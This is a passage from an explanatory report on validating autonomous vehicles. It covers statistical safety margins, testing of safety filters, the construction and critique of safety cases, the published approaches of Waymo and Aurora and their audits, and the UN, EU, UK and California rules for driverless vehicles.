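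With 99 recorded cases and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee requires the recorded and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

If q is 5 metres for the measured gap in the car-following example, the filter subtracts 5 metres from every reading. When perception reports 55 metres and the true gap is 50, the filter again requires braking of 1.4 metres per second squared. But when perception correctly reports 50, the filter uses 45 and requires 2.8, twice as much as necessary.

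The guarantee is also an average over driving conditions. If 90% of driving is in clear weather and 10% in rain, a margin that covers 99% of errors in clear weather but only 59% in rain still has 95% coverage overall. A vehicle needs far higher reliability than 95%. For a miss rate of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 recorded cases to give a finite margin.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because new errors no longer resemble the recorded ones. If the errors follow a bell curve and rain makes them 50% larger, a margin that used to cover 95% of them will cover only 81%.

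Closed-loop driving causes two further problems. First, consecutive errors in one drive are similar, so 1,000 readings from a single trip are not 1,000 exchangeable cases. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) avoids this by treating each complete run as one case, with starting states and disturbances drawn independently for each run. Second, using the margin changes how the car drives. For example, other drivers cut in more often when the car leaves larger gaps, and these cut-ins may be harder to predict than the recorded traffic. Engineers then have to record new runs with the margin in use and check that the coverage still holds.

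### Planning around likely failures

A planner can also use information about failures before a filter intervenes. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, built such a planner for the simulated four-way intersection where they had sampled collisions. Their original diffusion model took 25 seconds to produce 1,000 sets of sensor errors, which is too slow for driving, so they trained a one-step model that imitates it and takes 0.28 seconds.

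At each step, the planner generates 200 sets of errors that could cause a collision, simulates them, and keeps the 40 runs in which the cars come closest. It then chooses the actions that keep the automated car as far as possible from every position the other car takes in those runs. Near the intersection, where the sampler no longer works, the planner reuses its last samples and picks the most cautious of several possible accelerations.

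The only baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple rule-based driver:

| Planner | Simulations | Collisions per 10,000 | Share that did not arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With failure samples | 130,000 | 0.85 | 85.6% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 130,000 | 2.23 | 86.7% |

The rates correspond to 11 and 29 collisions, a 62% reduction (95% interval roughly 20 to 80%). The study gives no travel times, only the share of cars that failed to reach their destination within 23 steps. The new planner was no worse on that measure, so it didn't avoid collisions simply by waiting. However, more than 85% of runs with either planner ended before the car arrived, and any later collisions would not have been counted.

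The faster sampler also produced less varied failures. When the other car came from the north, its coverage of the real failures fell from 0.90 to 0.20. If the four roads are equally common, the north road accounts for almost 90% of the collisions in random simulation. The samples are also failures of the Intelligent Driver Model, so engineers would have to search for failures of the new planner itself to find what caused the remaining 11 collisions.

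### Testing the vehicle with its filter

Adding any filter changes the system under test, so earlier failure searches and probability estimates no longer describe it. Most of the old failures may disappear, but those that remain will tend to involve brakes that respond late, misjudged tire grip or undetected objects, because these make the filter fail too. Tests need to include these disturbances.

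Multiplying the planner's failure rate by the filter's gives the combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the filter misses 1% of dangerous situations. With independent failures, a mistake gets through once in a million hours. But if 10% of the planner's mistakes come from a perception error that also blinds the filter, the rate is about 11 times as high. Giving the filter its own sensors helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons than the planner's sensors.

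Engineers can test a safety filter on real hardware without endangering anyone. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025), a small-scale car with a safety filter drove on a laboratory track among virtual road users, kept its distance from a slow vehicle and gave way to a pedestrian. The size of the laboratory limited how complicated the traffic could be.

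A filter can also cause collisions, because braking hard for no reason can lead to a rear-end crash. When false alarms are too frequent, engineers tend to raise the threshold, and the filter then misses more real dangers. Suppose that a vehicle without a filter runs into something ahead once per million miles, and that a filter prevents 90% of these collisions. The filter also brakes hard unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles, and one in 200 of these events causes a rear-end crash. It then prevents 0.9 collisions per million miles and causes 0.5. If it braked unnecessarily twice as often, it would cause more collisions than it prevented, though they might be less severe.

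To measure this drawback, engineers must run the filter through long stretches of ordinary driving as well as dangerous scenarios. The simulated traffic behind the vehicle must include distracted drivers, or a filter that brakes too often will look safer than it is.

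## What makes a safety case credible?

Failure searches, probability estimates, proofs and safety filters each provide some of the evidence about whether a vehicle is ready for the road. In a safety case, engineers explain how this evidence fits together and why it is enough. According to Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the practice grew out of industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety-argumentation-by-design* is a more recent idea from the car industry. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that developers used to make a case by collecting the documents that standards call for, but that for automated driving they have to argue how the evidence shows that the vehicle is safe.

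### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Most safety cases follow a model of argument that Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. Suppose engineers *claim* that an autonomous truck will almost never hit a car that cuts in front of it. Their *data* are simulation results. The *warrant*, which links the data to the claim, is that the simulator behaves like the real truck, and the *backing* for the warrant is a set of track tests. "Almost never" is a *qualifier*. A *rebuttal* is an exception to the claim, such as "unless the brakes respond late".

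Safety engineers usually call such an exception a *defeater*. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines defeaters as factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a safety claim. Some concern the evidence, for example if the simulations used an old software release. Others concern the step from evidence to claim. These are easier to overlook because the conclusion can be wrong even when every document in the file is accurate.

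*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is a common way to draw the argument:

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The truck rarely hits cars that cut in |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Multiply the frequency of cut-ins by the chance of a collision |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Simulation report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Dry motorways, up to 90 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Sensor errors are independent |

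In a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, arrows with solid heads point from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. A diamond under a goal means the goal still lacks support. The third version of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added a way to draw counter-arguments, so a diagram can show which claims someone has challenged.

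A clear diagram can still present a bad argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Hawkins recommends separating the *risk argument*, which explains how the design controls each hazard, from the *confidence argument*, which explains why the evidence is trustworthy. Readers struggle to find the main reasoning when the two are mixed.

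A safety case's context matters more when nobody is driving. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what prevents misuse of an autonomous vehicle, or responds when it leaves the environment its safety case covers.

### What the three standards require

| Standard | Main concern | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software that malfunction | A short circuit disables the brake controller |
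| ISO 21448 | A design that works as intended but isn't good enough | The tracking program lags behind a car that cuts in |
| UL 4600 | The whole argument for a vehicle that drives itself | Nobody has shown that remote assistants answer correctly |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Engineers then set safety goals and turn them into requirements for hardware and software. In a braking example from RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, the goal is sufficient braking under all conditions, and the measures include two brake circuits and a mechanical backup. The standard also requires a safety case.

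Driverless vehicles fit this scheme badly. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) ask how to rate controllability if a passenger may be asleep. They also note that in machine learning, the training data act as the requirements, so engineers can't easily trace a written requirement to the part of the software that meets it.

ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. Engineers applying it look for foreseeable misuse and for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour without a malfunction, such as glare that obscures a camera's view. They have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable both in scenarios they know to be hazardous and in those they haven't yet discovered. Much of the research on failure search and probability estimation therefore falls under the standard.

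UL 4600 requires an independently assessed safety case for the complete system, including maintenance and the people who support it. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose one and defend it. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the case still holds once vehicles are on the road.

### How much risk is acceptable?

One criterion is that the vehicle should be safer than a human driver on average. Popov and colleagues say that matching the average German driver would mean fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours, and they expect the real target to be stricter. This criterion is easy to explain, and road data can eventually show whether a vehicle meets it. But an average can hide harm to a particular group. Suppose human drivers injure 100 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, while an automated fleet injures 50 occupants and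 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall by a third, but pedestrian injuries rise by half. Koopman and Widen criticise reliance on such totals in "Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety", published in a Safety-Critical Systems Club journal.

ISO 26262 defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. This definition can rule out behaviour that barely affects average risk, such as driving past school buses while children get off. However, people can disagree about what is reasonable, and Koopman thinks the definition sets too low a standard. He equates meeting it with not being dangerous enough to recall, and compares it with calling food safe because it isn't poisonous.

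A third option is to set a limit for each hazard or group of people. The fleet above would have failed a separate limit for pedestrians. The limits must still add up to an acceptable total, because many small risks can make a large one. Separate limits are also harder to check. At the 2025 US death rate, 272 million miles without a death are enough to show that a fleet is no worse than average. For a group that accounts for a tenth of deaths, the same test takes 2.7 billion miles.

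Meeting a numerical limit may not be enough either. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, "adequately safe" means that every risk is *as low as reasonably practicable*, so the maker must make further improvements unless their cost is out of proportion to the benefit. For automated vehicles, combining the criteria seems sensible, with the average safety of human drivers as a minimum and separate limits to protect people whose higher risk an average could hide.

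### A safety case for cut-ins

Suppose a developer claims that on dry motorways, at up to 90 km/h, a particular software release has fewer than 3 collisions per 100 million miles with vehicles that cut in front of it. Any contact counts as a collision, whoever is at fault. At 90 km/h, this limit is about 1.7 collisions per million hours, or a sixth of the German figure for all accidents, which leaves room for other hazards.

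Hawkins uses a six-step method by Tim Kelly. Engineers state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy, state what the strategy depends on and break the claim into smaller ones. They repeat this until evidence can support each claim directly, which is the last step. Here the strategy is to multiply the frequency of cut-ins by the chance of a collision:

- Close cut-ins happen no more than 2,500 times per 100,000 miles. Recordings show 2,000.
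- No more than 1.2 in a million cut-ins end in a collision. Of this, engineers allow 0.9 for familiar types of cut-in and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones.

Multiplying 0.025 cut-ins per mile by 1.2 in a million gives exactly 3 collisions per 100 million miles. Each kind of evidence supports a different part of the argument:

| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
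| Specification | "Gap above zero" rules out every collision | The gap ahead captures all contact | A car clips the side of the trailer |
| Simulator validation | Simulated cut-ins are realistic enough | Later driving resembles the tests | The real brakes respond half a second later |
| Failure search | Engineers know the main ways to collide | The search can find failures this rare | It misses a fault planted as a check |
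| Probability estimate | At most 0.9 collisions per million familiar cut-ins | Sensor errors are independent from second to second | Recordings contain errors that last for seconds |
| Proof | No collision unless an error exceeds 17 metres | The truck always brakes as strongly as modelled | A fully loaded truck brakes less |
| Safety filter | At most 0.3 collisions per million cut-ins come from unfamiliar types | The filter sees cars that the planner misses | Dirt on one sensor blinds both |
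| Road data | Cut-in frequency, and the collision rate after release | Traffic reacts to the truck as it did when recorded | A new release leaves larger gaps, so more cars cut in |

The simulations give a probability of 7.4 in 10 million for familiar cut-ins. With a relative error of 10%, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 8.9 in 10 million, just below the allowance.

But this estimate assumes that the errors are independent. Without that assumption, the proof and the bell curve guarantee only that the collision probability is at most 3.4 in 10,000, the figure from the first section. That allows up to about 670 collisions per 100 million miles, over 200 times the limit. If the errors persisted through 1% of cut-ins, the collision probability would be about 4 in a million, more than three times the limit.

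The claim about unfamiliar cut-ins is the weakest. If they make up 5 in 100,000 cut-ins, as in the earlier Good–Turing example, no more than 0.6% of them can end in a collision for the claim to hold. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 500 unfamiliar cut-ins without a collision. At one unfamiliar cut-in per million miles, the truck would have to drive 500 million miles, whereas 100 million miles without any cut-in collision would support the main claim directly. Engineers can stage strange cut-ins on a track to test the filter, but only ones they have thought of. The diagram should therefore mark this goal as undeveloped with a diamond. The developer could then narrow the operational design domain or restrict the truck to a small trial, where the claim would cover only a few vehicles with safety drivers.

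### Do several methods give independent evidence?

Corso and Katz, both from SISL, want regulators to require a variety of validation techniques. One reason, given on Corso's web page *Safety Validation*, is that formal and black-box methods together can cover more than either alone. Formal methods give the most confident results but often need significant assumptions, while black-box methods can handle complex systems but rarely give guarantees.

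The argument is correct but incomplete, because several methods can share one mistake. Suppose the failure search, the probability estimate and the proof all assume that the truck's brakes respond at once, when they take half a second. The three results would agree with one another but all be wrong. The gap closes at 6 metres per second, so the delay uses up another 3 metres, and a truck that misses two readings hits the car instead of stopping 2 metres short. This happens in about 2.2 of every 1,000 cut-ins, about 3,000 times as often as estimated.

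Adding more methods of the same kind hardly helps. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that their shared simulator leaves out the fault, that chance rises to about 5.1%. Using ten methods would only reduce it to about 5%.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares projects that combined many techniques. For a robot that grasps space debris, engineers used proofs, run-time checks, simulation and physical tests, but the transfer from simulation to hardware remained an open problem. For an underwater vehicle, the open problems were an uncertain environment and sensors that detected only part of it.

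It makes more sense to choose methods by their assumptions than by their names. For each important assumption, engineers can ask which evidence would still hold if it were false. A short session of braking tests on a track could expose the delay that the other three methods miss. *Fault injection*, which feeds corrupted data into the software, doesn't need a realistic nominal distribution. Koopman and Wagner report that it commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed, including failures to reject out-of-date data. The truck's lagging tracker could have a similar fault.

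Errors in the specification are harder to catch because people use the same rules to judge simulations and road tests. Someone will probably notice the damage if a car clips the trailer, even if no rule covers it. But if the truck illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone, the run looks like a success unless the specification includes that rule or a witness complains. Engineers who did not write the specification should therefore review passing runs for missing rules.

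### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the inquiry he led found that the design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees since the 1960s, and that there had been leaks for decades.

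The aircraft's manufacturers spent four years and several hundred thousand pounds writing its safety case. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one, and didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system where the fire started. Haddon-Cave's review concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. He still supports safety cases, but says they had created a culture of "paper safety".

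ONR's *Safety cases*, the UK nuclear regulator's guide for inspectors, now has an appendix on these failings. Two of them, assuming the system is safe and treating the case as paperwork, are also common criticisms of safety cases elsewhere.

### Looking for reasons the vehicle is unsafe

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which is called *confirmation bias*. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and Leveson is the best-known critic of how such an argument can encourage this bias. If a developer has already built the truck and announced a launch date, its engineers have a strong reason to accept that sensor errors are independent and little reason to check whether the tracker lags. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015)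 reports research showing that keeping this bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible.

In Hawkins's method, engineers pause after each level of the argument, list possible challenges to it, called defeaters, and deal with them before going further. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend recording each defeater and how engineers resolved it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. For the truck, the record might include the defeater "the tracker may repeat an old position", the recordings that engineers examined and the number of lasting errors they found. A list that contains only defeaters the team has already answered should make a reviewer suspicious.

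Independent assessment helps because the assessor has less reason to want a positive answer. Wilkinson's *Review of Leveson Paper* says that the British and Australian offshore oil regimes rely on regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously, and that Leveson gives this too little attention. But an assessor who only checks that the right documents exist adds little. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector who complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. An assessor of the truck's safety case should be able to rerun simulations, choose new scenarios and inspect the raw sensor data.

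### Can engineers put a number on confidence?

Some researchers assign a probability to each claim and combine them into an overall confidence in the safety case. For instance, if engineers are 95% sure of each of seven independent claims, they should be about 70% sure that all seven are true. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible-looking result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

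The truck example shows why the result can be fragile. If the sensor errors are independent, the truck has about 1.5 cut-in collisions per 100 million miles, and if they always persist, about 670. An engineer who is 90% sure of independence should expect an average of 68, far above the limit of 3. The engineer would have to be about 99.8% sure to bring the average below 3. Expert judgement can't reliably distinguish 99% from 99.8%, so it can't justify the number the safety case would depend on.

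Bloomfield and Rushby attach probabilities only after establishing that the argument is logically sound, and mainly for less critical systems or to judge remaining doubts. For the truck, collecting data on how long errors last, or adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, would be more useful than arguing over the percentage. Confidence intervals based on measurements still belong in the safety case, provided engineers state the assumptions behind them.

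### From paperwork to monitoring

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were too long, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and then sat on shelves. Large GSN charts could make this worse because their complexity can falsely reassure people. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For a robotaxi company, those people would include safety drivers, mechanics and remote assistants.

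Safety performance indicators make the case useful after release. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes *lagging* indicators, such as collisions, from *leading* indicators, such as how often a single sensor fails to detect pedestrians. Leading indicators can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but only if engineers choose them well.

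Suppose the truck's errors persist through 1% of cut-ins, enough to break the collision limit. A good indicator of this fault is how often the error stays above 5 metres for all three readings, which engineers can work out later from the full sensor recordings. Over a million miles and 20,000 cut-ins, the fault would raise the expected count from 80 to 111, too large a change to put down to chance. The truck would probably not have had a collision by then. Counting how often the truck misses two readings in a row would work less well, because the expected count would rise only from 44 to 46, too small a change to notice. The first indicator works better because it directly tests the assumption that errors are independent.

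Engineers also have to update the case when the software changes. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists frequent updates, changes in the environment and unforeseen situations among the things that can invalidate a safety case. If the case is well organised, engineers can trace which claims depend on the part that changed. If a release alters how the truck predicts other drivers, the braking tests may still be valid, but engineers should repeat the failure search and the probability estimate. They should also check behaviour that the change wasn't meant to affect, as Waymo's school-bus fault shows.

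Operators need to keep their part of the safety argument up to date too. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, note that much of the guidance on safety cases has focused on design. The truck's case also depends on clean sensors, maintained brakes and drivers or remote staff who know what to do.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

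There is little direct evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence in favour is poor. The main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on interviews and earlier literature, very little of which was systematic empirical work. Reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes. All three researchers work at the University of York, where much of the theory behind safety cases originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

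The most relevant findings come from offshore oil. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether the regulations improved safety culture, and some companies questioned the cost. Wilkinson helped to develop the British regime and later its Australian counterpart, so he isn't a neutral judge. The review also concerned perceived benefits, and better hazard identification does not necessarily reduce accidents.

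Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support the claim. Even a reliable comparison would be hard to interpret, because dangerous industries are more likely to adopt safety cases. Major accidents are also too rare for a before-and-after comparison to separate the effect of safety cases from that of new equipment or stricter inspectors.

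Habli and colleagues think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives, such as detailed rules for a particular industry, and in what circumstances. They recommend observing how engineers write and use safety cases, then testing rival explanations of how they might help or do harm. Researchers could plant known flaws in a vehicle's documentation and compare how many each approach catches, though this would not measure how many crashes each approach prevents.

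## What do published safety cases and regulators require?

Waymo, which runs robotaxis, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, have both described how they build a safety case, but neither has published most of the evidence in it. Outsiders therefore depend on auditors and regulators to check the unpublished evidence. The October 2023 crash of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is a hard test of how well auditors and regulators can do this.

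### How Waymo builds its case

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, as in ISO 26262. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, note that US law also requires this of vehicles on public roads. They divide the risk among three kinds of hazard:

- *Architectural* hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placement of the sensors.
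- *Behavioural* hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to other road users.
- *In-service operational* hazards come from running a transport service, such as a malicious person getting into the car.

Each kind of hazard needs *acceptance criteria*, conditions for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. For behavioural hazards, Waymo checks that its criteria together cover five things: how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, which driving skill is involved, whether the system is working normally, and whether the criterion applies to single events or overall rates.

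One of Waymo's tests puts the software into simulated conflicts that other road users start. The software has to do at least as well overall as NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. This provides the comparison with a sober, attentive driver that Waymo's road statistics lack, though only in simulation. Waymo needs other methods for conflicts that its own car starts.

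Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of diagrams. The tables list each claim and its evidence, with columns for limitations and rejected alternatives that Favarò and colleagues added to counter confirmation bias. Safety experts who don't run the tests write the case. The test owners then check the case for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

### Twelve criteria without their thresholds

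Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. Several of them resemble the academic methods:

| Academic method | Closest Waymo criterion | Not published with the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers turn road rules into testable requirements | Passing scores |
| Failure search | Simulated conflicts, and the rate at which new high-injury scenarios turn up | Passing scores and coverage targets |
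| Failure probability | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Predicted rates and the margin required |
| Monitoring | Staff watch for new risks and can suspend the service | The thresholds for suspending it |
| Formal proof | None | – |

The rate of new high-injury scenarios serves much the same purpose as the Good–Turing estimate, since if new ones keep appearing, that suggests many remain undiscovered. Waymo predicts collisions by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how those events could have turned out. This method relies less on an invented nominal distribution than the truck example did, but it is probably of little use for assessing situations that none of Waymo's cars has come close to.

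At Waymo, the owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo does not add the twelve results into a single number. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative total is not currently achievable for such a complex system. No criterion formally takes priority, although single events have blocked releases.

The board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as a cap on total mileage or a gradual rollout. If a release had a hidden fault that caused one serious crash per million miles, a 100,000-mile trial would have an average of 0.1 such crashes, while a fleet driving two million miles a week would have an average of two in the first week.

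Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on how to measure the combined risk and then on minimum benchmarks. This is a good reason not to present Waymo's targets as a standard for everyone, but a weaker reason to keep them private, since Waymo could publish them without recommending them to others. The 2023 paper omits the arguments themselves for a different reason, which is that readers need to understand the method first.

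An outsider can check Waymo's crash record after a release but not the prediction that justified it. If Waymo published each predicted collision rate before the release, anyone could compare it with the actual rate, which would test the simulator as well as the car.

### Aurora's 460 claims

Aurora's top-level claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora (2023) divides it into five:

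| Principle | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks |
| Continuously improving | Staff evaluate and resolve every safety issue they identify that poses an unreasonable risk |
| Resilient | It is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy |

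According to slides from Aurora (2024), its safety case contains 460 claims. For each claim, Aurora decides early what evidence would be enough, then collects and assesses it. The evidence can include simulation tests, performance on the road and redundant hardware. Setting the requirement first is a useful safeguard because engineers who have already seen the results may be tempted to accept whatever evidence they have.

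*Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025), by Aurora's safety chief, says that the company used the framework to approve its first driverless trucks, which began commercial service in April 2025, and has since completed safety cases for several releases.

Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework, so outsiders can check it for missing topics. This is harder with Waymo, which has published its criteria but not its tree of claims. But Aurora's five main claims don't include a crash rate, a failure probability, a formal specification or a threshold for "acceptably safe". Aurora says it shared the four levels so that partners, customers and the public could understand its confidence. It doesn't explain there why it stopped at four, though its slides are labeled "Proprietary".

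### What did the auditors examine?

Both companies have hired outside auditors. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited how it manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. They found that Waymo's safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body.

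This audit examined the process. It supports the claim that Waymo writes and maintains its safety case carefully, but Waymo's account does not mention the auditors rerunning simulations or recalculating crash rates. A company could follow an excellent process and still assume that its sensor errors are independent.

TÜV SÜD also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance staff and approved their training and procedures. Two months after Waymo announced this result, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Good procedures can't prevent every error, so one mistake doesn't discredit the audit. But it shows why a safety case needs a measured error rate for remote assistants as well as a certificate for their training.

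Aurora's auditor, the safety engineering company Edge Case, examined the claims in more depth. Over three months in early 2026, it reviewed the structure of the whole safety case and checked a sample of claims, which it chose itself, against the evidence. It concluded that the safety case was well structured and actively maintained, and that hard facts supported the claims.

The strength of this result depends on the sample size, which Edge Case did not give in its announcement. Suppose it checked 60 of 460 claims at random and found nothing wrong. About 20 of the other 400 could still be unsupported, because a random sample of 60 would miss all 20 about 6% of the time. An auditor who picks the riskiest claims would do better, but people outside the audit can't tell how much better.

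Neither audit was fully independent. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. Both auditors also used guidance from the AVSC. Aurora is a member of the AVSC and helped write its recent guidance on safety-case claims. There may not yet be a much better standard for auditors to use. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) states that systematic methods for evaluating these safety cases are underdeveloped compared with the effort put into constructing them.

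### What does the law require?

In December 2026, the main sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Safety case required? | Who assesses it? | Failure probability required? | Reports after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Yes | National approval authority | No | Safety monitoring results and specified occurrences |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Similar evidence, in a set format | National approval authority | Only an indicative figure | Safety-relevant occurrences |
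| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to later regulations | Government | No | Left mainly to later regulations |
| California DMV | Yes | DMV | No, but minimum test mileage | Collisions and police notices, among others |
| US federal rules | No | Nobody before launch | No | Certain crashes, and safety defects |

None of them requires a specification in temporal logic or a formal proof.

#### The UN regulation

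The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a *safety management system*, the organisation and procedures they use to control risk. Under the treaty behind the regulation, new rules take effect six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one is due to apply from about the start of 2027.

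The forum adopted a parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, for countries such as the United States that don't belong to that treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists its requirements as virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Countries may incorporate the regulation into their own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the regulation sets no single performance threshold.

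Older UN rules relied more on fixed tests. For example, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies a minimum following distance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that engineers can mark each test of such a requirement as a pass or a fail, whereas general requirements need an argument backed by quantified evidence. The new regulation relies more on such arguments. This suits driverless cars, because nobody can write a fixed test for every street, but two national authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The UN has drafted guidance on matters such as judging whether a simulator is credible, but the guidance adds no new obligations.

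#### The EU's indicative number

EU Regulation 2022/1426 comes closest to the probability estimates in the academic work. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, and the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. They may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

By the rule of three, showing this from road data alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total by June 2026. A manufacturer that adopts the figure before launch therefore has to rely heavily on simulation, and the approval authority has to judge the nominal distribution and the simulator used to produce the estimate.

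*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. It adds that neither makes clear how to deal with concerns beyond accident totals. One such concern is a car that passes school buses without hitting anyone.

#### The UK's careful and competent driver

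The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the UK government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, and it is closer to Waymo's NIEON model than to the human benchmark, drawn from police records, in Waymo's crash comparisons.

The Act doesn't define the standard numerically and leaves the form of the evidence to later regulations. The government says it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

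#### California and Washington

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which also allow driverless trucks. Manufacturers test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Applicants must also submit a safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness.

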